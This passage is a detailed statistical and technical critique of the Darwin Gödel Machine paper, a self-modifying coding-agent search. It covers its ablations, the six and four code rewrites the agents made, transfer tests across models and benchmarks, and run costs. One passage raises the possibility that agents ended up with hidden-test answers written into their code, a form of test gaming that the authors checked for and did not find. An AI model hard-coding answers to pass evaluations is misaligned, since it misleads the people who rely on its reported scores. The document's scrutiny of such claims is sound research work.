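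It is safe to assume that the fixed-modifier variant's score is based on 200 tasks, because 39.0% is exactly 78 of 200 and no whole number of tasks out of 60 rounds to it. The score is also consistent with the rule for the last stage of testing, which admitted only agents that had solved more than 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive. Under that rule, the variant's best agent must have solved at least 25 of the first 60 tasks, and so at most 53 of the other 140, or 38%.

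The assumption is more doubtful for the no-archive variant. A score of 23.0% would be 46 of 200 tasks, but an agent that qualified for the last stage under the usual rule would have solved at least 25 of the first 60 and so no more than 21 of the other 140. A fall from 42% to 15% is hard to believe. It is more likely that the agent solved 14 of 60 tasks (23.3%) and that somebody rounded this to a whole percentage for the table. The range for the gap would then widen to about 14 to 40 points, which is still far from zero.

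The greedy variant's score of 39.7% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200. The nearest possible scores are 39.5% and 40.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The score may exclude tasks that failed to return a result. Excluding one of the 200 tasks would give 39.7% if the variant solved 79 of the remaining 199, and so would excluding two from the 60-task stage if it solved 23 of 58. An average over three runs of 200 tasks could also produce the score (238 of 600), but the paper mentions no repeats of this variant.

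With 199 tasks, the range hardly changes, but with 58 it would run from about −4 to 25 points, and the SWE-bench result would no longer separate the greedy variant from the full DGM. The smaller number is plausible because 39.7% is just short of the 40% that an agent had to exceed to reach the last stage.

### What task-by-task results would add

The ranges in the table again treat the two agents' scores as independent. A better method compares the agents task by task and ignores the tasks on which they agree. Let b be the number of tasks that only the full DGM's agent solved, c the number that only the variant's agent solved, and n the number of tasks. The gap is then (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

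SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The full DGM's agent solved 22 more SWE-bench tasks than the fixed-modifier variant's agent, if both scores cover all 200. The certainty of this result depends on how many tasks each agent solved that the other didn't, and many pairs of counts would give a difference of 22.

| Solved only by full DGM's agent | Solved only by fixed-modifier agent | 95% range of the 11-point gap |
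|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 7 to 15 |
| 42 | 20 | 3 to 19 |
| 61 | 39 | 1 to 21 |

In the top row, the better agent solves every task the other solves and 22 more, which would be strong evidence of a real difference. The bottom row shows what we would expect if the two agents' successes were independent. The actual result is probably between these two cases.

Pairing would help less on Polyglot, where the gap to the fixed-modifier variant is only five tasks. Even if the full DGM's agent solved those five and every task the variant's agent solved, five differences in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The search used too few Polyglot tasks to show whether a difference of this size is due to chance.

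The paper reports only total scores, but its code repository links to the model output logs from all the experiments. If those logs include each task's test result, anyone could calculate b and c without rerunning any agents.

### Differences between whole runs

The ablation is meant to test whether the full DGM would usually find a better agent than the fixed-modifier variant. Even perfect task-by-task data would compare only one agent from each procedure.

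Only repeated runs can show how much scores vary from run to run, and the paper reports them only for the full DGM on Polyglot. Those three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If run scores are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth run is about 29% to 52%. The range is wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

The fixed-modifier variant's 28.0% falls just below the range of scores likely from another run of the full DGM, so it would be a slightly surprising result for such a run. The greedy variant's 30.0% falls just inside the range, and the no-archive variant's 14.0% is far below it. This analysis favors the full DGM somewhat more than the sampling ranges do, since those are consistent with no difference on Polyglot, but it covers only the 50 search tasks. A gap that is stable across runs on these tasks could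 still be smaller on others.

The calculation also doesn't account for how much the variants' scores vary from run to run. The no-archive variant could be especially erratic, since one bad rewrite early on affects everything that follows, but it failed on both benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. A second run of the fixed-modifier or greedy variant might easily end several points higher or lower, which matters a lot because the SWE-bench ranges come within about a point of zero.

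### Whether both parts are essential

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and open-ended exploration are both "essential for sustained performance gains". Their abstract says that the DGM "significantly outperforms" the variants lacking either one, although the paper reports no significance test for these differences.

Calling self-modification "essential" is too strong if it means that the system cannot improve without it, because the fixed-modifier variant nearly doubled the base agent's score on SWE-bench and exactly doubled it on Polyglot. The claim is more defensible when limited to "sustained" improvement. The variant's progress slowed early while the full DGM's continued, as one would expect if a weak modifier struggled with code that had become more complicated than its own. But this claim depends on the shape of one curve per benchmark. A search can go many iterations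 without a new best agent and then find one, so a flat stretch at the end of an 80-iteration run may not be a permanent limit.

The claim about open-ended exploration combines two ideas, one much better supported than the other. The no-archive variant shows that the DGM needs some way to avoid building on bad rewrites. The DGM may also benefit from generating children from weaker agents, but the evidence for this comes from the greedy variant, which recovered most of the loss without doing so. The original paper had only the no-archive variant, which could not separate the two ideas. By adding the greedy variant, Zhang and colleagues separated them and showed that the benefit specific to open-ended search is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

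Judging by the table, the archive and self-modification probably both help. Their effects are about 10 points each on SWE-bench and slightly less certain than the word "significantly" implies.

### Missing controls

The variants had the same number of attempts as the full DGM, but a full DGM run on SWE-bench cost more than twice as much as a run of either the fixed-modifier or the no-archive variant, probably in part because more of its children worked and went on to further tests. With equal spending, the variants could have made many more attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates, even at a higher cost. This assumes that the variants had stagnated, which a longer run would have tested. An equal budget would probably not let the no-archive variant catch up, but it could narrow the gap between the fixed-modifier variant and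 the full DGM.

The ablations would be cheapest to repeat on Polyglot, where testing an agent on 60 tasks costs a small fraction of what it does on SWE-bench. Three runs of each variant, matching the three existing runs of the full DGM, would give a much better estimate of the 8- and 10-point gaps if they also used more search tasks.

No variant removes both parts either, for example a greedy search in which the base agent writes every change. The greedy and fixed-modifier variants each lose about 10 points on SWE-bench, but these losses need not add up. Self-modification may be most useful when the archive supplies good modifiers, in which case removing both would lower the score little more than removing one. If the two parts help independently, a variant without either should end near 29%. No variant replaces o1's diagnosis with something simpler, such as a fixed list of common features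 for coding agents. All four procedures used o1's diagnosis, so their scores can't be used to measure how much of the gain depends on it.

The DGM's workflow improvements include making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best one, which can raise a score without any improvement in the agent's tools. Another control, without the search, could give the base agent, say, three attempts per task and the same method for choosing between them. This would show how much of the rise from 20% comes from making more attempts.

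## What the changes to the agent's code were

The best SWE-bench agent descends from the base agent through six of the run's 80 rewrites, and the best Polyglot agent through four. Zhang and colleagues print each of these rewrites as a diff, which lists the lines removed from a file and the lines added, so readers can see what the search found and how much of it was already available.

### The six changes on SWE-bench

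The base agent made one attempt at a task and submitted the result, even if it had edited no files or only test files, which could not fix the bug. A new function, `is_patch_valid`, rejects any patch that changes no files or only test files. After a rejection, the agent restores the original code and tries again, up to three attempts in total, with a note in the prompt that the solution must change the main source files.

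The function treats a file as a test only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_` or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy keeps its tests inside the package, in folders such as `astropy/table/tests/`, so the function treats them as source code and accepts a patch that changes only tests. The only consequence is a missed retry. The rewrite never mentions Django, but it still suits Django and Sphinx, which supplied 178 of the 200 search tasks, better than Astropy, the third project.

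Another change let the agent read selected lines of a file. The base agent's editor cut off part of the output when it displayed a long file, so relevant lines might be missing. The new `view` command takes an optional line range, such as `[200, 240]`, and returns only those lines.

The next rewrite replaced the editor's `edit` command, which overwrote a whole file, with `str_replace`, which replaces one piece of text. Suppose the file `/repo/shop.py` has a function that should return a price including tax but returns only the tax:

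```python
def total(prices, tax):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * tax

def average(prices, tax):
    return total(prices, tax) / len(prices)
```

To fix it with the old command, the model has to send the whole file again:

```
command:   edit
path:      /repo/shop.py
file_text: def total(prices, tax):
               subtotal = sum(prices)
               return subtotal * (1 + tax)

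           def average(prices, tax):
               return total(prices, tax) / len(prices)
```

With the new command, it sends only the text to find and the text to put in its place:

```
command: str_replace
path:    /repo/shop.py
old_str: return subtotal * tax
new_str: return subtotal * (1 + tax)
```

The command replaces the old text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. If the model had sent just `subtotal`, which occurs twice, the command would have returned an error and left the file unchanged. The same happens if the model reproduces the line incorrectly and sends text that isn't in the file.

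An overwrite has no such check, so if the model makes a mistake while copying out `average`, the mistake goes into the file without warning. The risk grows with the length of the file. A model that miscopied one line in 10,000 would introduce an unwanted change in about one in ten rewrites of a 1,000-line file.

The fourth rewrite deals with long conversations. A foundation model can process only so much text at once, and the files and command output from a long attempt can exceed that limit. The old code logged the resulting error and raised it again. The new code has the model summarise everything except the last two messages, then continues with only the summary and those two messages, although according to a comment in the code, the results of earlier tool calls are also kept word for word. If the last two messages are too long on their own, the code hits the same error and retries, with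 no limit on the number of retries.

The fifth rewrite has the agent produce up to three candidate patches. Because the limits on attempts and on candidates are both three, the agent makes three full attempts at every task, even if the first patch looks fine. It tests each valid patch with the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and converts the test report into a score. A foundation model then compares the candidates and picks one.

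Regression tests can rule out a patch that breaks something, but they are a poor test of whether a patch fixes the bug. The project passed most of them before the patch, so a harmless but useless patch can get a perfect score. The agent can't run the hidden tests that check the fix, so the choice between several harmless patches depends on the model's judgement.

In the fifth version, each new attempt started without any information about the earlier patches. The sixth rewrite adds those patches, their scores and their test reports to the prompt, with an instruction to either address their limitations or explore a different approach. The patch with the highest regression test score is now selected automatically, and the model chooses only between patches that tie for first place.

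### The four changes on Polyglot

The Polyglot search found a similar combination of repeated attempts and a finer-grained editor. Its first rewrite lets the agent make up to three attempts at an exercise. After each attempt, the agent runs the test command for the exercise's programming language, and if the tests fail, it adds the results to the prompt for the next attempt. It stops once an attempt passes.

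The official tests are hidden here too, so the agent must rely on the other tests in the folder, including any it wrote itself. A wrong solution that passes a weak test ends the loop early. If all three attempts fail, the agent submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt failed fewer tests.

The second rewrite let the editor view a range of lines, replace a unique string, insert text at a given line and undo the last edit. Unlike the SWE-bench agent, the Polyglot agent kept the command for overwriting a whole file.

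The third rewrite changed only the insertion command. Text inserted at line 5 used to go before that line and now goes after it. The command still accepts no line number below 1, so it can no longer insert text at the top of a file, where imports often go. The search kept this agent anyway, and its descendants inherited the fault.

The fourth rewrite makes the feedback between attempts more detailed. It extracts the names of failed tests and the error messages, compares the latest attempt with earlier ones, and adds advice such as fixing runtime errors first. It has separate rules for reading Python, JavaScript and Rust test output. For Go, Java and C++ it counts words, treating every "ok" as a passed test. A "not ok" line therefore counts as one pass and one failure, and every mention of the exercise "book-store" counts as a pass. These errors can mislead the model on its next attempt, but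 they can't make a failed run look like a success, because the agent uses the test command's exit code to determine whether a run succeeded.

### What the starting code already held

The paper's abstract lists "peer-review mechanisms" among the improvements the DGM discovered. On SWE-bench, people had already written much of the code for this. The unchanged lines around the edits in the first diff already import functions called `get_report_score` and `score_tie_breaker`, and they include part of a prompt that tells the model to run the regression tests.

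The fifth rewrite also calls two functions, `get_regression_tests` and `run_regression_tests`, that none of the six diffs adds. Each diff identifies the version of the file before and after the change, and no version is missing between the three rewrites of `coding_agent.py`. Both functions must therefore have been in that file from the start, and Zhang and colleagues' repository lists it as the main implementation of the initial agent. The six rewrites also leave the file containing the tie-breaker unchanged.

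The base agent didn't use any of this when solving a task. The DGM wrote the loop that produces several patches, added the rules for choosing between them and connected the existing functions to it. This is useful engineering, but a smaller step than inventing a review process from scratch. The diagnosis prompt also contained the agent's code, so o1 could see that it had an unused function for breaking ties between solutions.

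The Polyglot agent also started with a table, `TEST_COMMANDS`, that already listed the test commands for each language. The first rewrite added the code that runs these commands and reads their output.

### Two designs for a finer editor

Zhang and colleagues use two agents from the SWE-bench run to show how much a feature's details can matter. Both came from attempts to let the editor change part of a file. Agent 6 scored 23.3%, and agent 24, whose rewrite introduced the `str_replace` command described above, scored 40.5%.

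Agent 6 kept the old `edit` command and gave it three modes: overwriting the whole file, changing lines by number, and replacing one string with another throughout the file. Its string replacement had no uniqueness check, so changing `42` to `100` would also turn `1420` into `11000`.

The design has a worse problem in a safety check that was supposed to protect the surrounding code. After a line or string edit, the editor compares the first three lines of the new file with the first three lines of the old one, and does the same for the last three. If either pair is less than 70% similar, it cancels the edit. Suppose a file begins with

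```python
import os
import sys
import json
```

and the model inserts `import re` above these lines. The old and new openings share 20 characters in sequence, out of 32 and 30, which gives a similarity of 2 × 20 / (32 + 30), or 65%. The editor therefore rejects an entirely ordinary edit. Adding a short function at the end of a file will often fail for the same reason. The model can still overwrite the whole file, but then it is back to the base agent's method.

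These faults make it plausible that agent 6's editor was worse than agent 24's, but some of the 17-point gap between their scores may come from earlier changes. Agent 24's parent could already view a range of lines, while agent 6's rewrite started from the base agent's original editor.

The scores also cover different tasks. Agent 24's 40.5% is 81 of 200, and agent 6's 23.3% is 14 of 60. The 95% range for the gap is about 4 to 30 points. On the same 60 tasks, agent 24 must have solved at least 25 to reach the last stage of testing under the usual rule. This is at least 11 more than agent 6 solved, so the different tasks do not explain the gap.

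The two parents also received different instructions. One of o1's suggestions was to replace `edit` with a `str_replace` command, and the other was to allow editing by line or token. The paper seems to print them under the wrong headings, because the suggestion labelled as agent 6's matches agent 24's code and vice versa. With the headings swapped, each parent built roughly what o1 suggested. The better design therefore came from a better suggestion, so this pair is not evidence that a more skilled modifier writes better versions of the same feature.

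### How new the features were

Agent 24's distinguishing feature, editing by string replacement, was already in a published scaffold for the same foundation model. Anthropic reports that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, which consisted of a simple prompt, a Bash tool and an editing tool. Its engineers tried several ways of editing existing files and found string replacement the most reliable. Their tool takes an `old_str` and a `new_str`, makes the change only if there is exactly one match, and otherwise returns an error so that the model can try again. The DGM's version works the same way and uses the same two parameter names.

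This scaffold was public before the DGM paper. In December 2024, Ganhotra's *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compared it with OpenHands, the human-built agent that Zhang and colleagues later used for comparison. He found that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added its own system message.

The rest of the editor also has a close precedent in a text editor tool that Anthropic released in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, lists the tool's commands and notes that it resembles an earlier one from the company's computer-use beta. The table compares the March 2025 tool with the DGM's editors.

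| Editor feature | Base agent | Anthropic's tool | Best SWE-bench agent | Best Polyglot agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Overwrite a whole file | yes | not listed | no | yes |
| View a range of lines | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Replace a unique string | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Insert text at a line | no | yes | no | yes |
| Undo the last edit | no | yes | no | yes |

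The Polyglot agent ended up with all the features of Anthropic's tool, plus the old overwrite command. The command names `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit` are also the same. Such a close match is unlikely to have arisen independently.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code in both runs and may well have known this interface from its training. Anthropic's documentation lists a version of the tool for that model, `text_editor_20241022`, dated the same month the model was released. But Claude's training can't be the whole explanation, because on SWE-bench o1, an OpenAI model, proposed `str_replace`, `old_str` and `new_str`. Those names could have come from o1's training data or from the code and logs in its prompt.

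The base agent looks much like Anthropic's scaffold without the better editor. Its description of the Bash tool covers escaping, the lack of internet access and how to run commands in the background, all of which Anthropic says its own description covers. Both editors take absolute paths. According to its description, the base editor did not support partial edits or partial viewing, which are close to the two features that both searches then added.

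The search therefore seems to have largely restored a known design, at least for the editor. Anthropic had already reported a score of 49% for the same model with a simple hand-written scaffold, so most of the DGM's 30-point gain, from 20% to 50%, reflects how far the base agent started below existing practice. Anthropic's figure covers all 500 tasks and the DGM's covers at most 200, but OpenHands' scores on the two sets differed by only two points, so the mismatch in tasks probably matters little.

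Zhang and colleagues say they kept the base agent simple on purpose, which is a fair defence. The DGM was not instructed to add string replacement and had to select that design over alternatives such as agent 6's. Rediscovering a good solution is a reasonable first test for a search method because the experimenters know what a good result looks like.

The test is weaker when the models may already know the solution. A search that can recall standard features and add them would be useful to anyone with a poor scaffold, but it might stop making progress once it had added them all. A run that started from Anthropic's scaffold, which scores around 49%, would be much better evidence of whether the DGM can go beyond what people have built.

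The design that the search recovered is still in use. Epoch AI uses an "Anthropic-style" text editor in its own SWE-bench runs, and Anthropic reports 77.2% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with only a Bash tool and file editing by string replacement. Anthropic has since dropped `undo_edit` from the editor for its Claude 4 models, so one of the Polyglot agent's additions may not have been very useful.

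### Better tools or more attempts

The six SWE-bench changes improve the score in two ways. The new editor makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. The candidate patches give the agent more attempts, which help only if it can learn from earlier ones or recognise which patch is right. If an agent solves a task on 40% of its attempts, three independent attempts will include at least one correct patch 78% of the time, but picking one of those patches at random would still succeed only 40% of the time.

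The paper gives a score for agent 24, partway along the lineage, that helps separate the two. If the paper lists the six changes in the order they happened, agent 24 had the check for unusable patches, the line ranges and string replacement, but none of the later changes.

| Agent | Score | Changes since the previous row | Gain in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 20.0% | | | |
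| Agent 24 | 40.5% | unusable-patch check, line ranges, string replacement | 20.5 | 12 to 29 |
| Best agent | 50.0% | conversation summaries, candidate patches, feedback between attempts | 9.5 | 0 to 19 |

About two thirds of the gain appeared before the agent began making three full attempts at every task, so extra attempts can't explain most of the improvement. The last third is barely distinguishable from zero, and the winner's curse probably inflates it. The extra attempts also make the final agent more expensive to run.

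The comparison with Anthropic's scaffold supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports 49% with a single attempt per task, which ends when the model decides that it has finished or runs out of context. The DGM's best agent reached about the same score with three attempts, so each of its attempts was probably still less effective. One possible reason is that Anthropic's prompt outlined a suggested approach to the problem, and none of the DGM's six rewrites added anything similar.

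No experiment in the paper measured how much each change contributed. The ablations removed parts of the search, such as the archive, but did not remove individual features from the finished agent. The lineage includes scores from before and after each change, but each pair of scores is a single noisy comparison.

The dip at iteration 4 illustrates how little such a comparison can show. If agents are numbered by iteration and the diffs are in order, the change that produced that agent added either a check for unusable patches or an option to view a range of lines. Neither seems likely to make an agent much worse, since the first only replaces patches that were bound to fail and the second adds an option the model doesn't have to use. The dip was probably noise, which weakens the paper's use of it as an example of a worse agent leading to a better one.

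A direct test would remove one change at a time from the best agent and run each of the six reduced versions on the same 200 tasks. The losses might not add up to 30 points, because some of the changes depend on each other. For example, putting earlier patches and test reports into the prompt between attempts makes conversations longer and summaries more useful. A simpler experiment would give the base agent only the new editor. If that alone brought it close to 40%, most of the DGM's gain on SWE-bench would come from a feature Anthropic had already published.

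## Tests with other models, benchmarks and programming languages

Zhang and colleagues also tested their best agents with different foundation models, on the other benchmark and in other programming languages. These transfer tests are stronger evidence than scores on the search tasks. The search could not select agents for their transfer results, so luck and adaptation are less likely to inflate them.

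The tests with other models on SWE-bench reused the search's 200 tasks, so they could show whether a scaffold suited only one model, but not whether it suited only Django tasks. Because o1 saw the hidden tests, an agent might also have ended up with answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand, found no sign of this, and cite the transfer results as further evidence against it. But answers written into the code would work with any model, so among the transfer results, only those on other tasks support this conclusion.

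*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a paper on a later system that combines features from different lineages of agents, also argues that SWE-bench Verified alone is not enough to evaluate self-evolving agents. It adds Polyglot to cover more languages and SWE-bench Pro to cover longer tasks.

The table compares the base agent with the best agent from each run, here called the SWE-bench agent and the Polyglot agent. The ranges treat the two scores as independent, as before.

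| Agent | Tested on | Model | Tasks | Base agent | Best agent | Gain in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 32 to 49 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 200 | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 1 to 19 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 225 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 | 7 to 22 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 225 | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | −7 to 10 |
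| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 225 | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | −8 to 10 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 200 | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 | −4 to 13 |

The paper doesn't name the model or the number of tasks for the two tests that switch benchmarks, but the scores suggest both. In the Polyglot test, the baseline of 14.2% implies o3-mini, because the base agent scored 14.2% with o3-mini and 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench agent's 28.9% is 65 of 225 exercises. In the SWE-bench test, the baseline of 20.0% matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and neither of the other models, and the Polyglot agent's 24.5% is 49 of 200 tasks. Each test therefore seems to have used the usual model for its benchmark.

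### Other models on SWE-bench

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, four months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the base agent solved 38 of the 200 tasks and the SWE-bench agent solved 119. This gain of 40.5 points is larger than the 30 points measured with the original model, though chance could explain the difference. Nobody chose the agent for its score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the winner's curse should inflate this result much less. The SWE-bench agent's scaffold clearly also helps a model other than the one used in the search.

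OpenAI's o3-mini is a harder test because it comes from a different developer. It solved 66 tasks, up from 46, which is a third of the original gain. The 20-percentage-point difference between the two gains has a 95% range of about 8 to 32, so some of the benefit seems to depend on the model. The new editor may suit Claude especially well, since its string-replacement command closely matches one that Anthropic had published for Claude. Or o3-mini may be worse at long tasks in large projects, whatever tools it has. Testing o3-mini with several editors in the same scaffold would help distinguish these explanations.

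### Other models on Polyglot

Most of the Polyglot agent's 37-exercise lead over the base agent disappeared when the agents ran on models other than o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the Polyglot agent solved 75 exercises and the base agent solved 72. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they solved about 83 and 80. Running the same agent twice could easily produce a difference of three exercises.

Both ranges extend to about 10 points, so neither test alone rules out a moderate improvement. The average gain across the two tests is 1.3 points, with a range of about −5 to 8. Even the top of that range is half of o3-mini's 16-point gain.

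Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Polyglot results, in the same words they use for the SWE-bench ones, that the improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models) and are not tightly coupled to the model used in the search. For the Polyglot agent, the evidence suggests the opposite. The paper gives the SWE-bench figures in the main text and the Polyglot figures only in an appendix. Sakana AI's announcement makes a stronger claim, that the improvements are "not merely adaptations overfit to its model or task", and uses the SWE-bench agent as its example.

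Claude may already have been doing much of the testing and retrying that the Polyglot agent's loop added, since the base agent lets the model run commands and revise its work until it stops on its own. The loop would then have made o3-mini do what Claude already did. One could check this by counting how often each model ran tests in the base agent's logs, which Zhang and colleagues published.

### Changing the model or changing the scaffold

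These results also allow a direct comparison between using a different model and using the scaffold that the search found.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Change only the model | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| Change only the scaffold | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| Change both | 59.5% | 33.3% |

The model changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench, and from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on Polyglot.

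On Polyglot, switching the unmodified base agent to a different model worked about as well as 80 iterations of search. The base agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) solved three more exercises than the Polyglot agent with o3-mini, a gap too small to show which is better. The search had already used this Claude model to write the code changes that improved the scaffold for o3-mini.

On SWE-bench, the base agent scored no higher with the newer Claude than with the older one. Its scores with all three models were within four percentage points of each other, whereas the SWE-bench agent's scores ranged from 33.0% to 59.5%. The base scaffold apparently limited performance so much that the choice of model made little difference.

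With a better model, the base agent would still have had only one attempt per task and an editor that could only overwrite whole files. Anthropic reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) with a simple scaffold, which also suggests that the model could solve many more tasks than it did in the base agent.

Polyglot exercises mostly need a solution in one short file, so overwriting the whole file does little harm. Claude's main difficulty there was probably working out the solution, which a better editor doesn't help with. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. With the base agent, it scored less than half as high as Claude, but the new scaffold removed nearly all of the difference. A scaffold can evidently make up for some of a model's weaknesses, so a model without those weaknesses has less to gain.

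The effects of the two changes don't simply add up. If they did, making both changes would have given 49% on SWE-bench and about 48% on Polyglot. The actual scores were 59.5% and 33.3%. Sampling error could explain the excess on SWE-bench, but not the shortfall on Polyglot.

How much a scaffold helps depends heavily on the model it uses. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the same six rewrites raised the score by 10, 30 or 40.5 points depending on the model. The 30-point headline gain reflects how poorly the base scaffold worked with one particular model, and the DGM would not necessarily gain as much with another.

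### From one benchmark to the other

The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot is the paper's best evidence that a search found general improvements. The agent came from a search that used only Python projects and only Claude to solve tasks. On Polyglot, it used o3-mini to solve short exercises, mostly in other languages. It solved 65 exercises, about twice as many as the base agent's 32.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also nearly matched the agent evolved on Polyglot, which solved 69 exercises. On exercises not used in its search, the Polyglot agent solved an estimated 28.6%, almost the same as the SWE-bench agent's 28.9% on the full benchmark. Evolving on Polyglot therefore seems to have given little advantage on exercises outside the search.

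This gain may come from fixing an easy weakness, since the base agent did badly on Polyglot with o3-mini but much better with Claude. Both searches produced agents that make repeated attempts and use a finer-grained editor, and either feature might have fixed the weakness. The paper doesn't report a run of the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude, which would show whether its scaffold helps a model that already does well in the base agent.

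The Polyglot agent was also tested on SWE-bench, where it solved 49 tasks and the base agent solved 40. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "outperforming" the baseline and count it among "consistent performance gains across benchmarks". But a gap of nine tasks is well within sampling error, and the Polyglot agent's score is less than half of the SWE-bench agent's 50.0%.

The Polyglot agent's score of 24.5% is surprisingly low, because its editor can also view a range of lines and replace a unique string. Agent 24, the intermediate agent in the SWE-bench run, scored 40.5% with the same model soon after gaining those features. If the editor were responsible for most of Agent 24's improvement, the Polyglot agent should have scored much higher.

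The way the Polyglot agent runs tests may explain the difference. Its loop uses a fixed command for each programming language, which works for small exercises but may not work for a project like Django, which has its own test runner. If the command fails regardless of the patch, the agent will discard two possibly correct attempts, give the model misleading feedback each time and submit the third attempt. The Polyglot agent also kept the old command for overwriting whole files, which the model may have continued to use. Alternatively, agent 24 may have benefited more from its check for unusable patches, which the Polyglot agent lacks, than from its editor.

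The two runs also started from different versions of `coding_agent.py`, each with its own code for running tests. Moving an agent between benchmarks therefore requires changes that the paper doesn't describe. A poor fit between the agent and its new setup could have lowered either transfer score.

### From Python to other languages

For the language test, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search using only Polyglot's Python exercises and then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. They compared it with the base agent, Aider and the agent from the search that used all six languages. They show the results in a bar chart and describe them in the text without giving percentages.

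According to that description, the Python-only agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search. It did slightly worse on the other languages, but still substantially better than the base agent and Aider. The small loss is expected. The agent from the full search had, for example, separate rules for reading JavaScript and Rust test results, which would not have helped in a search that used only Python tasks.

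Polyglot has only 34 Python exercises, so a slight improvement on Python could easily be chance. For two agents that each solve around 40% of the exercises, the gap would have to be about 23 percentage points to stand out from sampling error. The other five languages have 191 exercises, enough to detect a gap of about nine points if the test used all of them. The Python-only search also had at most 34 exercises for comparing its agents, which makes it more likely to have picked one that scored well by chance.

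Transfer between languages is a fairly easy test for the DGM because the foundation model can already code in all six languages. An editor that replaces a unique piece of text also works equally well on Python and Rust. In addition, Polyglot often includes the same exercise in several languages. Of the ten Python exercises among the 50 search tasks in the main Polyglot run, seven also appear in another language in the DGM's task lists. "Wordy", for example, appears in Python, Java, JavaScript and Rust.

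The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot is better evidence of transfer between languages, because the search that produced it used only Python and entirely different tasks. The agent solved 33 more of Polyglot's 225 exercises than the base agent did, and some of that gain was almost certainly in languages other than Python. Only 34 of the exercises are in Python, so for the whole gain to come from Python, the base agent would have had to solve at most one of them and the SWE-bench agent at least 33.

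The Polyglot exercises are small, so it is still unclear whether the agent could fix bugs in large projects written in languages such as Java. *Mendel Gödel Machine* points to multilingual versions of SWE-bench, which would test the same kind of task in other languages.

### How general the improvements are

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect "general skill acquisition rather than overfitting". This is reasonable for the SWE-bench agent, at least within coding, because it beat the base agent with two new models and on a new benchmark. Only its gain with o3-mini on SWE-bench was close to the margin of error.

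The evidence for the Polyglot agent is much weaker. Its three gains in the table average 2.4 points, with a 95% range of about −3 to 7. All three are positive, which is slightly encouraging but would happen about one time in eight if the changes made no difference. A small general benefit is possible, but one far smaller than the 16 points the agent gained with o3-mini on Polyglot.

The difference may have arisen because the SWE-bench search tested its leading agents on 200 tasks, compared with 50 on Polyglot, so it was less likely to favour changes that helped on only a few tasks. SWE-bench tasks also require finding the right code in a large project and editing it without breaking anything else, which may favour tools that are more widely useful. But the comparison includes only one agent from each benchmark, so the difference could also be due to chance. Testing the best agents from the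 other two Polyglot runs with Claude would show whether the weak transfer is typical.

The transfer tests also don't show whether self-modification or the archive makes agents more general, because Zhang and colleagues report transfer results for agents from the full DGM but not for the best agents from the fixed-modifier, no-archive or greedy variants. The fixed-modifier variant's best agent might do just as well on Polyglot as the full DGM's SWE-bench agent.

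## What the runs cost

Cost probably explains some of the gaps in the evidence, such as the single run of each method on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the full DGM on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. A run of the fixed-modifier or no-archive variant cost about $10,000, and they give no figure for the greedy variant. Two more runs each of the full DGM and the fixed-modifier variant would have cost about $64,000.

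The Darwin Gödel Machine paper estimates that testing one agent on 60 tasks costs $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini, or about $5.83 and 8 cents per task. At that rate, testing all 80 new agents on all 500 SWE-bench tasks would have cost about $233,000, so it made sense to score them in stages. But testing only the best agent on the 300 tasks the search never used would have cost about $1,750. Even at three times the usual rate, it would have cost $5,250, which is small compared with the cost of the search.

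### Rebuilding the SWE-bench bill

The total can be roughly estimated from the $350 figure. Each working child attempted at least 60 tasks, and each of the others attempted at most 10.

| | Full DGM | Fixed-modifier | No-archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working children, $350 each | 41: $14,350 | 26: $9,100 | 26: $9,100 |
| Other children, $58 each | 39: $2,275 | 54: $3,150 | 54: $3,150 |
| Sum | $16,625 | $12,250 | $12,250 |
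| Reported total | $22,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

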